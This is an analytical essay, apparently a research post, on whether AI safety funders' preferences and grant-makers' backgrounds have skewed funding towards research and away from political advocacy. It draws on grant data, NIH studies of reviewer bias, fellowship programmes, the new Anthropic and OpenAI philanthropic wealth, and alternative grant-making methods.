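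A shortage of proposals doesn't prove that funders discouraged them. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, says Coefficient had not received good applications for many projects it considered critical. It had to look for founders for projects it wanted, such as a credible scorecard of AI companies and work to develop and promote technology for verifying agreements. Supporters of theoretical research also complain that funders' tastes hold their subject back. Supporters of almost any neglected field could say the same, so the claim that funders' preferences hold back advocacy needs evidence specific to advocacy.

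### When funders rely on one another

Several independent funders would weaken the loop, because applicants who fail with one can try another. Suppose there are five, and each approves 20% of advocacy proposals and 40% of research proposals. If they decide independently, an advocacy proposal has a 67% chance of getting at least one grant, and a research proposal has a 92% chance. If four of them copy the first, the chances are 20% and 40%. Research proposals are then twice as likely as advocacy proposals to be funded, compared with about 1.4 times as likely when funders decide independently. In the model, three rounds would reduce advocacy from 20% of proposals to about 14% with independent funders, but to 9% with copying.

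Funders have good reasons to consult each other. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023) describes evaluating applications for the Long-Term Future Fund. Some applicants had produced nothing with an earlier grant, and investigations sometimes found credible evidence of plagiarism or faked data. A new funder that didn't ask around might fund these people. But a new funder can't easily tell whether others rejected a project for good reasons, bad reasons or reasons that don't matter to the new funder, or whether they ever looked at the project.

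Linch gives an example of how funders' independent decisions can help. Linch had concerns about one applicant and tried to investigate, but another funder had already made the grant, apparently without the same checks. As far as Linch could later tell, none of the concerns were justified. If the other funder had waited for Linch's opinion, a good project might have lost time or money.

When funders decide independently, a harmful project is more likely to be funded, because only one of them has to misjudge it. If each of five independent funders had a 5% chance of approving such a project, there would be a 23% chance that at least one approved it. Funders who fear that a clumsy campaign could damage the whole field therefore have more reason to defer to each other about advocacy than about research. Deferring may be sensible, but it would also make any mistaken preference for research harder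 to correct.

Projects can also get funding too easily when donors copy other funders. Several donors told one of Linch's colleagues that they had funded projects because they were confident the Long-Term Future Fund would have done so. The fund had already rejected some of those projects. Linch worried that publishing rejections would start an informational cascade, in which people follow earlier decisions instead of examining the evidence.

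By 2023 the fund and one team at Open Philanthropy had been sharing information fairly systematically for about a year. Linch thought funders should tell each other about things the others couldn't discover, such as a failed private project or serious doubts about someone's character, but not that a proposal had failed to meet their own standard. That rule would help funders avoid dishonest applicants without spreading one funder's preferences to the others. But one commenter worried that private conversations would spread an acquaintance's opinion of an applicant's work among funders who should judge that work for themselves.

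Funders can reach the same opinion without copying each other if they ask the same advisers. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in 2016 that relying on its own network risked leaving many decisions to an insulated group who reinforced each other's views. This is especially likely with advocacy, because few grant-makers know politics well. One person who evaluated CAIP for the Survival and Flourishing Fund told CAIP that they weren't a Washington insider and had mainly deferred to people who were. If five funders consult the same two insiders, an advocacy group that fails to impress those two may be rejected by all five.

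## Evidence for and against a funding feedback loop

Nobody has tested the whole loop, because funders keep most of the necessary records private, such as which proposals they rejected and what those applicants did next. Some of its steps are easier to check. Studies of American health research show that reviewers favour work close to their own, though the effect is small, and that it takes a lot of money to make scientists change direction. In AI safety, the evidence consists mostly of headcounts, anecdotes and trends with several possible causes.

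### Grant-makers' backgrounds

In 2025 Green-Lowe used LinkedIn and the funders' websites to look up the careers of the people who evaluate AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He counted someone as a political expert only if they had several years of full-time work in politics or government, including at least one job in which they tried to persuade people to adopt a political position. Policy research at a Washington think tank did not qualify.

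He counted someone with two to four years of political experience, or an unclear record, as half an expert, and someone with about a year as 15% of one.

| Background | People | Weight as political experts | Weight as researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear political expertise | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Borderline | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| About a year of political experience | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mainly research | 15 | 0 | 15 |
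| Total | 31 | 5 | 19 |

The result is 3.8 researchers for each political expert. This ratio depends a good deal on how one classifies the five borderline cases, some of which were unfilled jobs at Longview. Counting all five as political experts would lower the ratio to 2.2, and counting all five as researchers would raise it to 8.6.

Green-Lowe also put a few recent graduates in the research group, reasoning that university had shaped how they think. Muehlhauser has since said that four of the people on his team joined straight from university or around the time of graduate school, and such people may be no more attached to research than to politics. The count also leaves out outside advisers and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous evaluators. Even so, people with political experience seem to be a clear minority however these careers are classified.

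Green-Lowe thought this explained why, by his account, funders had made about three research grants for each advocacy grant. But he got the three-to-one figure by counting employees at governance organisations, not grants, so the two ratios look alike partly because of what he chose to count.

Even a perfect match wouldn't show that grant-makers' backgrounds caused the grants. A funder that had already decided to support research would hire people who could judge it. Both ratios could also have a common cause. Most people who know a lot about AI risk are researchers, so funders and non-profits would both end up employing many of them. Five funders are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

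Green-Lowe concluded that the preference for research was personal, partly because he believed he had ruled out the good reasons for it. Open Philanthropy's staff have said that most of the money went to developing talent and basic knowledge, rather than to advocacy for specific measures, because they were very uncertain about how large the risks were, when they might arrive and what would reduce them. This reason could be a rationalisation, but a former lobbyist might also find it persuasive.

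One comparison between funders does support Green-Lowe's argument. He considered the Survival and Flourishing Fund above average in political expertise, and advocacy groups received a much larger share of its AI money in 2025 than their estimated share across the whole field. But the fund spends Jaan Tallinn's money, and Tallinn may simply like advocacy more than Dustin Moskovitz does.

### Reviewers who judge their own field

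Better evidence on reviewers comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of scientists evaluate research grant applications. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied the effect of having committee members who work in an applicant's own area. Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* reports that each additional permanent member with related work raised the chance of funding by 3%. Li focused on permanent members because they are more influential than temporary ones.

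Higher approval could reflect expertise rather than bias, since a specialist may recognise a good proposal that others miss. An earlier version of the study, Li (2013), explains how to distinguish the two. If related reviewers merely know more, their presence should help strong applications and hurt weak ones, whereas bias should change the chances of every application in their area, whatever its quality.

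Li therefore needed a measure of quality that didn't depend on who won the money. She used the publications and citations from applicants' preliminary work, which they often published even if the NIH rejected their applications. She found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area, and that on balance their knowledge improved decisions slightly more than their bias worsened them.

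This supports the first step of the loop, in which evaluators favour the kind of work they know. It also supports Green-Lowe's proposal that funders hire people with political experience, though partly for a different reason. Such people would bring their own bias, but they should be better at recognising bad campaigns as well as good ones, so some advocacy groups would lose funding.

Li's result is also a reason to be wary of strict conflict-of-interest rules. According to a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, its usual practice is for managers to withdraw from decisions about romantic partners, very probably about employers and housemates, and probably about close friends. By default, they only disclose weaker connections. Green-Lowe thinks this practice favours researchers who know each other through work. Tighter rules might reduce the favouritism but would also remove some of the people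 best able to judge a proposal.

The effect Li measured is small. If an application would otherwise have a 20% chance of approval, one extra sympathetic reviewer raises it to 20.6% if the 3% increase is relative, or to 23% if it means percentage points. In the simple model of the loop, funders approve research twice as often as advocacy. A gap that large would take about 24 extra sympathetic reviewers if the increase is relative, or about seven if it is in percentage points.

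AI safety funders could easily be more biased than NIH committees. Two medical scientists from neighbouring subjects have far more in common than an AI researcher and a lobbyist, and a single grant-maker at a small fund has more influence than one member of a large committee. Li's study found this kind of bias among careful, expert reviewers, but we can't infer from it how strong the bias is at Coefficient Giving.

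### How far applicants follow the money

The loop also requires applicants to change what they propose. The closest measurement again comes from the NIH, which sometimes invites applications on a particular disease, population or method. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how scientists responded to 453 such invitations from 2006 to 2009, typically worth $2 million to $3 million. He compared the subject of each invitation with what applicants had published before.

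The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* reports that scientists were much more likely to respond to a funding opportunity if the subject was close to their existing work. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an estimate from an early version of Myers's paper that the NIH would have had to quadruple the funding, an extra $1 million a year, to move a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers described as a small difference in practice. That implies an increase from about $330,000 to $1.33 million. The published paper's abstract omits the estimate, so it is best treated as a rough guide.

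If AI safety applicants were as reluctant to change subject as the NIH scientists, past grants would have a fairly weak influence on what established people propose, and advocacy's share of proposals in the model would fall slowly. But NIH scientists who ignored an invitation could apply for an ordinary grant on a subject of their own, while an AI safety advocate has few other funders to try. Someone at the start of a career also gives up much less by choosing a different subject.

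Lobbyists would also have to change their work much more than Myers's scientists did. A Capitol Hill veteran who can't get funding for a campaign would probably lobby on another issue rather than start writing papers on AI governance. The difficulty of switching could therefore weaken one part of the loop, because fewer people would disguise advocacy as research, but strengthen another, because more advocates would leave AI safety.

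The same costs make it hard to correct an imbalance by persuading researchers to become lobbyists. The extra $1 million a year in the early version of Myers's paper is nearly two-thirds of CAIP's budget for ten people, though a scientist's grant often pays for a laboratory too. Hiring people who already know how to lobby looks cheaper.

Myers also found that more productive scientists tended to pursue the targeted grants. Their extra output may have more than made up for the extra cost. A clear and generous call for advocacy projects might likewise attract better applicants than funders see now. If it did, that would suggest that the present pool is a poor sample of the people who could do the work.

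Li told the American Economic Association that a student from a minority group or a rural institution might see a clubby field and decide not to enter it. This is a reasonable guess about how bias affects outsiders, but her data cover only people who applied.

### Training programmes by type

The former CAIP employee claimed in September 2025 that more than ten fellowships trained people for AI safety research and none trained them to go directly into advocacy. The first half of the claim seems right. Clay collected profiles of more than 600 people from nine fellowships that he thought could lead directly to a job, and most of the nine focus on technical or governance research. The clearest exceptions are Talos, which prepares people for European policy careers, and Tarbell, which trains journalists.

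The second half was already slightly wrong. A commenter replied that his organisation had run its first AI Safety Advocacy Fellowship that year, with a week on engaging policymakers and grassroots advocacy. The fellowship seems to have taught advocacy in a broad sense that includes journalism. The former employee welcomed it as a big improvement.

By 2026, people interested in policy or advocacy work had more programs to choose from. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track*, offered £12,000 for three months of work outside traditional research and invited people with experience in issue advocacy. It listed policy engagement among the skills the field most needed. Successif, which helps professionals move into AI safety, ran the *AI Policy Strategy Fellowship (2026)*, a free 17-week course on turning research into legislation, regulation or advocacy. The Federation of American Scientists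 (FAS) has a fellowship in which people write a policy memo and a strategy for persuading the officials who would have to carry it out.

Other programmes still combine policy with research. Fellows in the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* receive a stipend of $18,000 or $24,000 and can draft briefings and organise meetings as well as do research. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* took place in Washington but centred on a research project. The Future of Life Institute's *Fellowships* support researchers, and the institute paused applications for autumn 2026 while it reconsidered the programme.

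PauseAI US offered the most direct lobbying practice. *PauseCon US* (De Simone, 2026) invited people to a four-day conference in Washington that April, where they would learn grassroots lobbying and meet their elected officials.

| Main emphasis | Programmes | How close they come to lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Research | MATS, PIBBSS, ERA and Pivotal; GovAI in Washington; Future of Life Institute | Fellows mostly do research projects |
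| Applied policy work | IAPS; FAS; Talos | Fellows write for officials and may meet some |
| Several kinds of non-research work | GovAI's Applied Track; Successif | Advocacy is one option |
| Public engagement | Frame; Tarbell | Fellows mostly address the public |
| Grassroots lobbying | PauseCon US | Volunteers meet elected officials, but only for a few days |

There still seems to be no long, full-time programme mainly for training professional lobbyists on AI safety. An aspiring lobbyist could now combine several existing programmes, which is a lot better than the options a year earlier.

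The response to Frame, a programme for people who make videos and other content about AI safety, suggests that an invitation can attract many applicants. More than 150 people applied for its first cohort, which ran from January to March 2026, and 11 got in. According to *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, by Frame's co-founder, 60% of them later received funding or contracts, some from the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI. *Meet the Fellows* reports hundreds of applications for the 14 places in the second cohort.

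That is what we would expect if suitable people had been waiting for a sign that someone would pay them. But a talent for making videos is more common than ten years' experience in Congress, and some of Frame's fellows already had an audience. The co-founder was also raising money for the second cohort, and nobody has reported how the rejected applicants did. Frame's experience is decent evidence against a general shortage of communicators, but we can infer little from it about lobbyists.

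The new programmes also don't fully fit the claim that trainers only prepare people for existing jobs, because they appeared when few groups were hiring advocates, though funders' interest was growing. On the research side, Clay found that more than 10% of fellows went on to another fellowship, so some programmes may be training people faster than employers can hire them.

### Papers and grants

If grants determined what people worked on, subjects with little grant money should produce few papers. The 323-event dataset's compiler tested a similar prediction by comparing itemised grants with the number of papers researchers posted to a large online archive.

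Interpretability is the clearest exception. Papers on it rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, but the dataset contains only about $1 million in grants specifically for the subject. The field produced about 37 times as many papers as would be expected from those grants.

Spending by AI companies accounts for much of the difference. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both publish interpretability research without needing grants. Investors put $50 million into Goodfire, an interpretability company, which is nearly 50 times the listed grants. The dataset also has $83.6 million in grants that the compiler couldn't assign to a safety subject, and some of that money may have paid for interpretability.

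So researchers don't have to depend on donors' preferences when someone else wants their results. Advocates for regulation are less likely to get funding from the companies they want to regulate. Anthropic's $20 million for Public First Action is an important exception, but few groups could count on a similar gift.

Interpretability's growth was not unusual either. The compiler's count of AI safety papers, which includes each paper only once, rose from 351 to 3,813 over the same four years. That is nearly an elevenfold increase, compared with less than tenfold for interpretability. People were being drawn into the whole field, probably more because of ChatGPT than because of any funder's preferences.

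In governance, funding outpaced publications. That could mean funders created the subject by paying people to enter it, which would be evidence for the loop. But governance researchers often publish reports on their own organisations' websites, which a count of papers in a scientific archive misses, so the field could look over-funded even if its researchers were writing a lot.

The history of theoretical work on the basic nature of agents is more suggestive of a feedback loop. The dataset contains few events in this area after 2021, and the last is MIRI's move into policy and communications in 2024. The dataset's compiler thinks donors lost interest because experiments with language models had become more important. MIRI attributed its move to slow progress and a lack of time, so at least one group left for reasons that had little to do with grants. The area had also received more money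 than its paper count would predict, although part of the reason is that its current name is fairly new.

The compiler warns that the explanations for these trends are personal interpretations, and that keyword searches pick up irrelevant papers and miss relevant ones. The number of events in each subject also depends on how thoroughly the compiler searched for them. A bigger problem is that all the itemised money comes from 79 grants, so one or two large grants can determine whether a subject looks well funded.

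Funding for evaluations of AI systems grew sharply within two years because new funders arrived, without existing funders having to change their preferences. The dataset contains no itemised grants for evaluations before 2024 and about $97 million since, mostly from new government institutes in Canada, Australia and Europe. However, several of the figures are programme budgets covering several years, not money that researchers have received.

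The dataset has no figures for lobbying, which doesn't produce scientific papers, so the comparison covers only research. Research doesn't seem to follow grants very closely where companies also fund it. Advocacy may depend much more on donors.

### When funding stopped

A sudden loss of money may be a better test, because its cause lies outside the field. The largest such loss was the collapse of the FTX Future Fund, which distributed money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund began in February 2022 with plans to spend about $160 million. By August it had made at least $18.7 million in AI safety grants, or about $32 million by a broader estimate. FTX collapsed that November, and some recipients had to return money.

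The field kept growing. The number of AI safety papers rose from 427 in 2022 to 890 in 2023, and governance grants grew by nearly 80%. The Survival and Flourishing Fund increased its giving from $18.1 million to $42.3 million. That increase, which included some money for other causes, was larger than the combined total of all the AI grants anyone has traced to FTX by name.

The collapse of FTX doesn't tell us much about the loop. OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month, and the sudden public interest in AI could have hidden the effects of a large loss of funding. The FTX Future Fund had also operated for less than a year, which was hardly long enough to change what people trained for. Its grants supported research, policy and field-building, so losing them didn't show what happens when funders prefer one of these areas.

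The effect on particular groups was easier to see. Redwood Research received $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy and $6.6 million from FTX in 2022. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave it $5.3 million, 69% less than the two funders' combined total the year before. Redwood set out its research programme on AI control that same year. The drop in funding may have led to the new programme, but a research group can also change direction because of what it has learned. A proper study would compare FTX's grantees with similar groups that FTX had turned down.

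In 2024, Good Ventures withdrew from some of the areas that Open Philanthropy's staff had supported. This may be a cleaner test, because the donor's willingness to fund these areas changed while most of the people who evaluated proposals stayed the same. If applicants stopped proposing projects that the staff still liked, they would have been responding to the money rather than to the staff's preferences.

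*An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* says that Moskovitz had vetoed funding for governance groups willing to work with the political right and for community-building among rationalists, the movement associated with LessWrong. The reviewer also suspected that the Long-Term Future Fund was short of money because Open Philanthropy had stopped supporting it, but asked the fund's staff to correct this if it was wrong. These are one critic's claims, without dates or amounts.

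The first area would be the most interesting to study. Open Philanthropy's staff have called AI policy work with conservative audiences especially urgent and neglected, and said they regularly recommend right-of-centre opportunities of this kind. If the reviewer is right about the veto, a group could have impressed the staff and still been unable to get Good Ventures' money. A study could check whether such groups stopped asking for funding.

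Nobody has published the number of applications, so there is no way to know whether they fell. The number would be hard to interpret anyway, because Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 gave every AI policy group a strong reason to work with Republicans, which could have increased proposals despite the veto. The reviewer wants Coefficient Giving to publish a list of projects that its staff would support if the donor agreed. The list would help other funders and let people see whether such projects became rarer over time.

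### Gaps that attracted no good applications

Muehlhauser says that many critical gaps drew no good applications. A feedback loop or a shortage of capable founders could explain this, but his examples slightly favour the shortage. He wants, for instance, better ways to monitor AI models' written reasoning and more independent auditors, which need at least as much technical skill as political skill. If funders' preference for research had caused the gaps, these should have been among the easiest to fill. But he mentions only a few of the dozens of gaps he has in mind, so the rest could be different.

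Coefficient Giving also has trouble filling its own jobs. In May 2026 it extended the deadline for a recruitment round because too few people had applied, even though Muehlhauser expected each new grant-maker to direct more than $30 million in the first year. A bias against advocacy can't explain a shortage of applicants for grant-making jobs.

One commenter on his appeal, who has sometimes evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gave another reason people might not come forward. He had seen organisations plead for staff, receive applications from thousands of clever people and reject nearly all of them. He no longer encourages suitable friends to apply. Another commenter asked whether Coefficient would want a specialist in improving human intelligence, got no reply and decided that applying would probably be a waste of time.

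These are rare first-hand examples of people staying away because they expect rejection. But they concern jobs rather than grants, and the generally low chance of success discouraged the first commenter's friends. An advocate could be discouraged in the same way from approaching a funder that had no preference for research.

Groups can also be short of money when funders like them. The same commenter named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and four of them do technical research or train researchers. Muehlhauser replied that a group may want more donors besides Coefficient, or may be waiting for someone to assess its request. In other cases, the extra money would do some good, but less than other grants would. Advocacy groups may be short of money for the same reasons, in which case their shortage would be weak evidence of bias.

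### Foundations and social movements

The NIH studies are about scientists, whose work has little in common with political campaigns. Sociologists and historians have studied how foundations affected the civil rights and environmental movements. Their findings are less precise, but those movements are much more similar to AI safety advocacy.

J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert, in *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), compared the history of foundation grants with the growth of black protest in the United States. They found that foundations mostly reacted to a movement that local groups had already built, and gave more after protest had grown. Foundations favoured moderate groups and those with professional staff, so they influenced which organisations prospered but not whether the movement arose.

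The civil rights movement could begin without funders because it had churches, students and a large number of people with an urgent grievance. AI safety advocacy has had no comparable base, which makes it more dependent on funders. It may gain one if the public's growing dislike of AI leads more people to join or give money.

In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), Megan Ming Francis uses archives to trace relations between the NAACP, the leading civil rights organisation of the early twentieth century, and the Garland Fund, a left-wing foundation. The NAACP had put the fight against lynching and mob violence first. Francis argues that the fund used its money to push the organisation towards education instead, and calls this "movement capture". In 1930 the fund agreed to provide about $100,000 for a legal campaign, though it eventually paid much less.

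This is good evidence that a funder can change what an established advocacy group does, even without paying much. But it is a single case, and other things were also changing the NAACP's priorities. The new direction wasn't obviously a mistake, because the legal campaign led to the Supreme Court's 1954 decision against segregated schools, though nobody can know what the organisation would have achieved against racial violence with the same effort.

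Tim Bartley's *How Foundations Shape Social Movements* (2007) describes funders who were even more active. These foundations coordinated their grants to build up forest certification, in which an independent body checks that timber comes from well-managed forests, and they brought environmental groups into the system. Even groups that preferred to protest outside shops ended up helping, because their campaigns gave retailers a reason to buy certified wood.

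Bartley's account supports the idea that funders shape a field through what they create as well as what they reject. It also suggests that funders can do something about a lack of proposals, since the foundations wanted organisations to work on certification and succeeded in getting them to do it. AI safety funders with similar determination could probably get more advocacy, though the forest campaigners already had experienced activists to draw on.

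### Records that could settle more of it

The Survival and Flourishing Fund probably has the best data on whether evaluators' backgrounds matter. According to comments on the review of funders, its evaluators state their interest in each proposal and declare conflicts of interest. They then draw a curve for each group showing how much good each further dollar would do, and the software highlights where they disagree most. Comparing these curves could show whether evaluators with political experience value the same advocacy proposals more highly than researchers do, but the commenter who described the system said the real data were confidential.

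An experiment that randomly assigned proposals to evaluators would be more convincing. If people with political experience approved 40% of advocacy proposals and researchers approved 20%, about 80 proposals per group of evaluators would usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a gap of three percentage points, like the larger reading of Li's result, would require almost 3,000 per group. AI safety funders could therefore detect a severe bias, but not a mild one.

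Testing whether rejection drives advocates away would require following applicants after the funding decision. The Long-Term Future Fund's scoring system offers a way to do this. With a threshold of 2.9, applicants who averaged 2.8 and 3.0 must have been about equally promising, but only those with 3.0 were funded. If most of the rejected advocates had left AI safety two years later while the rejected researchers had found other support, that would be strong evidence for one of the loop's most important steps. The fund may need to combine many years of applications to have enough advocates near the threshold.

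People who never apply are the hardest to study. A funder could ask successful and unsuccessful applicants what they would have proposed if they could have spent the money on anything. It could also ask experienced lobbyists outside the field whether they had considered working on AI and what put them off. If most had never heard that anyone would fund such work, a public invitation might solve much of the problem.

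Anyone could repeat Green-Lowe's count of grant-makers' careers each year and compare it with published grants. His explanation will look stronger if advocacy grants usually rise only after a funder hires people with political experience. If the grants rise first, the funder had probably already changed its mind and then hired people to suit its new priorities.

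## Whether new donors and new grant-making methods alter the pattern

New donors with different preferences make a funding feedback loop easier to break. Staff and founders of AI companies will soon have far more to give than all the current AI safety funders. But many of them are researchers, and they may take advice from existing funders or give through channels that exclude lobbying groups. Funders and their critics have also proposed or tried several new ways of choosing projects.

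### Wealth from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic's 5 Biggest Rivals*, they opened at $111.50 on the first day and closed at $88.30 on the second.

Fortune (2026) reported in January that all seven Anthropic co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* puts that pledge at $112 billion at the offer price. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that about half the staff use a scheme in which the company adds shares to their gifts. Anthropic adds three dollars for every dollar from longer-serving staff and one for every dollar from newer staff.

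The company has also promised 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, which it will own. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the board can add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value. The estimates below for the staff pledges, the match and the fund come from TechCrunch, as reported in UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*.

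| Source of money | Approximate value | Known or likely limits on advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledge | $112 billion | None announced |
| Staff pledges | $23 billion | Usually charities only, if staff use donor-advised funds |
| Anthropic's match | $53 billion | The same |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion | No lobbying or political giving from its Anthropic shares |
| OpenAI Foundation | $325 billion | Gives within its own themes |

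The rows use different share prices, and the co-founders' gifts may overlap with the staff pledges, so adding the rows up would give an unreliable total. The last figure is 26% of OpenAI's latest valuation of about $1.25 trillion. Olson gives $130 billion for the same stake, which corresponds to a valuation of $500 billion.

Little of this money is available yet. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic*, 2026). In August its finance chief told staff it was aiming to list in 2027 (Kanchwala, *OpenAI CFO Sarah Frier Tells Employees Not To Worry About Anthropic's IPO*). In November its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would go public eventually but gave no date. Less is known about what OpenAI's staff plan to give.

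Share values could also change a lot. Between the opening price and the second day's close, the Public Benefit Fund's roughly 850 million shares lost about $20 billion, more than ten times what the whole AI safety field was likely to receive in 2026. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives had managed to give away most of their fortunes.

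Even a small part of the money would matter, though. If the staff pledges and the match, $76 billion together, were paid out evenly over ten years and a tenth went to AI safety, that would be $760 million a year, nearly half the middle estimate for the field in 2026. If 2.5% of that went to direct advocacy, advocates would get $19 million a year. That is about as much as the estimate for all direct advocacy in 2025, so new donors could double the money for advocacy without changing its share.

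### Why the new money may favour research

TechCrunch's interviews with staff and institutions suggest that the money will mostly go to groups associated with effective altruism and to AI safety research. Some of it will go to animal welfare and global health, which many effective altruists also support.

The matching scheme may push staff further towards funding research. If it covers only charities, as many such schemes do, a $10,000 gift to a research charity becomes $40,000 at the higher rate, while the same gift to a 501(c)(4) is unmatched. To choose the 501(c)(4), an employee would have to think a dollar of lobbying was worth four dollars of research. An advocacy group with charity status could receive the match but would have to lobby within the legal limits.

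New donors may also rely on the same advisers as existing ones. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* names Coefficient Giving and Longview among the organisations well placed to advise them. Muehlhauser says Coefficient already advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give. If the new donors follow this advice closely, a thousand of them could add less variety to the funding than two or three who make their own choices. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has said he doesn't expect Coefficient to be overwhelmingly dominant.

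Anthropic's own political giving suggests the opposite. If the Scripps News account is right, the company gave about $40 million to Public First Action, twice the estimate for all direct advocacy in 2025. But these were company gifts, so we can't infer from them what its staff will support.

The OpenAI Foundation fits the prediction more closely. Its AI programme has no theme for advocacy for regulation, though it could still fund applied policy work on any of its themes. Wealth from OpenAI has also funded advocacy against regulation through Greg Brockman, a major donor to Leading the Future who later dropped a planned second gift.

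### Donors with stakes in AI companies

One critic argued in 2026 that Anthropic's staff could become the main funders of the groups meant to oversee Anthropic. The critic didn't accuse them of bad faith, but argued that people who work together, know the same researchers and own shares in the same company may agree about what good safety work looks like. Groups whose work helps the company would then grow, and groups that want to stop it would struggle. The critic compared this to a drug company paying for the institute that evaluates its drugs, which is a problem even if the drugs are good.

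Several funders have publicly known ties to AI companies. Moskovitz and Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, were both early investors in Anthropic. A spokesperson for Moskovitz and Tuna told The New York Times that the couple moved their Anthropic stake to a non-profit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and one of the company's founders runs the foundation's AI programme.

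Giving shares to a charity removes the donor's personal gain but leaves a subtler conflict of interest. If the charity holds $1 billion of Anthropic shares, a law that reduces the company's value by 10% also leaves the charity with $100 million less, so even a donor who cares only about doing good has a reason to dislike that law. The charity can avoid this by selling the shares and buying a broad range of other investments.

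Tallinn's record is the best evidence against the critic's argument. He wants off-switches and speed limits on AI development. His fund supported CAIP and recommended money for MIRI, which wants to halt the work that makes his shares valuable. Anthropic's staff may vary just as much in their giving, and public money could reduce dependence on them. Daniela Amodei, another Anthropic co-founder, told Fortune that the company ran its research and business teams separately so that researchers could be open about harm from AI. That separation may protect research inside the company, but it doesn't affect where employees donate.

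Anthropic's support for Public First is weaker evidence that the pattern is changing, because a company can favour some regulation while opposing stricter rules, as Anthropic did when it suggested changes that helped weaken SB 1047. A better test would be whether Anthropic's staff give to groups that want to halt the company's work.

The critic predicted that over the next five years, money from Anthropic shares would exceed 40% of funding for AI safety non-profits, and groups that recommend binding limits on AI would grow more slowly than the rest. Slower growth wouldn't prove that financial interests were responsible. Employees who joined Anthropic because they thought safety research could succeed would probably fund it even if they owned no shares.

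### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's procedure

New methods of choosing grants could help no matter who the donors are. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's procedure mainly addresses the step where evaluators who don't understand a proposal outvote someone who does.

1. A group applies for a quick "speculation grant", typically of up to $400,000, and the same application enters it for the next main round.
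2. Evaluators declare their interests and conflicts, then draw a curve of the value of extra money for each group.
3. Software gives each evaluator a notional budget and spends it on the groups that person values most, allowing for money that other evaluators have already assigned.
4. Evaluators discuss their largest disagreements and can change their curves.
5. The fund recommends grants, and the donor decides whether to make them.

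Suppose three evaluators have $1 million each. One thinks an advocacy group's first $600,000 would do more good than any other grant, and the other two would give it nothing. If they averaged their scores, the group would probably not be funded, but with separate budgets the first evaluator can fund it alone. This is roughly what happened to Encode in 2025, when one panel recommended far more money for it than another did.

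The same feature makes it easier for one enthusiastic evaluator to fund a harmful campaign. Discussion should help prevent this if another evaluator knows about the danger. The procedure also can't help advocates who never apply, or groups without the legal form the fund requires.

Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka of LessWrong announced in 2026, uses a faster version of the same procedure. Its first backers include Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund. It planned to run four rounds a year and to give about $20 million in the first. The deadline for that round was 23 August, and recommendations were due two months later.

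Frequent grant rounds would help groups with little in reserve. Even a two-month wait would have been too long for CAIP in May 2025, but a group with three or four months' reserves could survive it. However, if donors who once decided separately now rely on the same evaluators, a group that those evaluators reject will have fewer other donors to approach.

### Regranting through Manifund

Regranting means giving several people their own budgets and letting each choose projects without a committee's approval. It weakens the part of the loop in which funders copy each other, because an applicant has to persuade only one person. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants, worth $5.1 million, that 22 people had made by June 2026.

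In the cycle that began in April 2025, they made 146 grants worth $2.0 million, an average of about $14,000. Judging by the grants' titles and descriptions, about $240,000, or 12%, went to public engagement, including a feature film, a blogging fellowship, journalism, videos and a musical. The only grant clearly for a campaign for a particular policy was $10,000 to promote an AI treaty between the United States and China.

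Thomas Larsen, the CAIP founder who left in 2024, is one of the regrantors. He gave away about $100,000 in this cycle, roughly $80,000 of it to theoretical research. Evidently, people who have worked for an advocacy group don't always fund advocacy. But Larsen had already become pessimistic about political change, and he may have seen few advocacy projects that needed such small sums.

Regranting did reach some projects that other funders had missed. Neel Nanda gave $60,000 to the blogging fellowship because he thought it had been overlooked. Several regrantors supported Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, partly because it had trouble getting money elsewhere. But many of the people making these grants work in technical research and know each other's projects. Donors who want more advocacy would also need to give budgets to experienced campaigners, and the budgets would have to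 be bigger. At $14,000 each, about nine grants would pay for one month of CAIP's work.

### Separating ideas from the people who carry them out

The Institute for Progress runs an open call, the Launch Sequence, for projects that would prepare the world for advanced AI. People can suggest a project even if they don't want to run it. The institute helps turn a selected idea into a plan, publishes it, introduces it to donors and looks for someone to lead it. It pays $10,000 for a published proposal and $1,000 for a published idea.

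This addresses the weak applications that funders receive when they expect one person to identify a gap, design a project and run it. A governance researcher could submit one of Green-Lowe's orphaned policies, and the institute could look for a lobbyist to promote it. The lobbyist would only have to show that they could carry out the plan.

Atlas Computing, another non-profit, wants to employ people full time to find and plan neglected projects. These employees would have more time than freelance contributors to learn why earlier attempts failed, but they would cost more.

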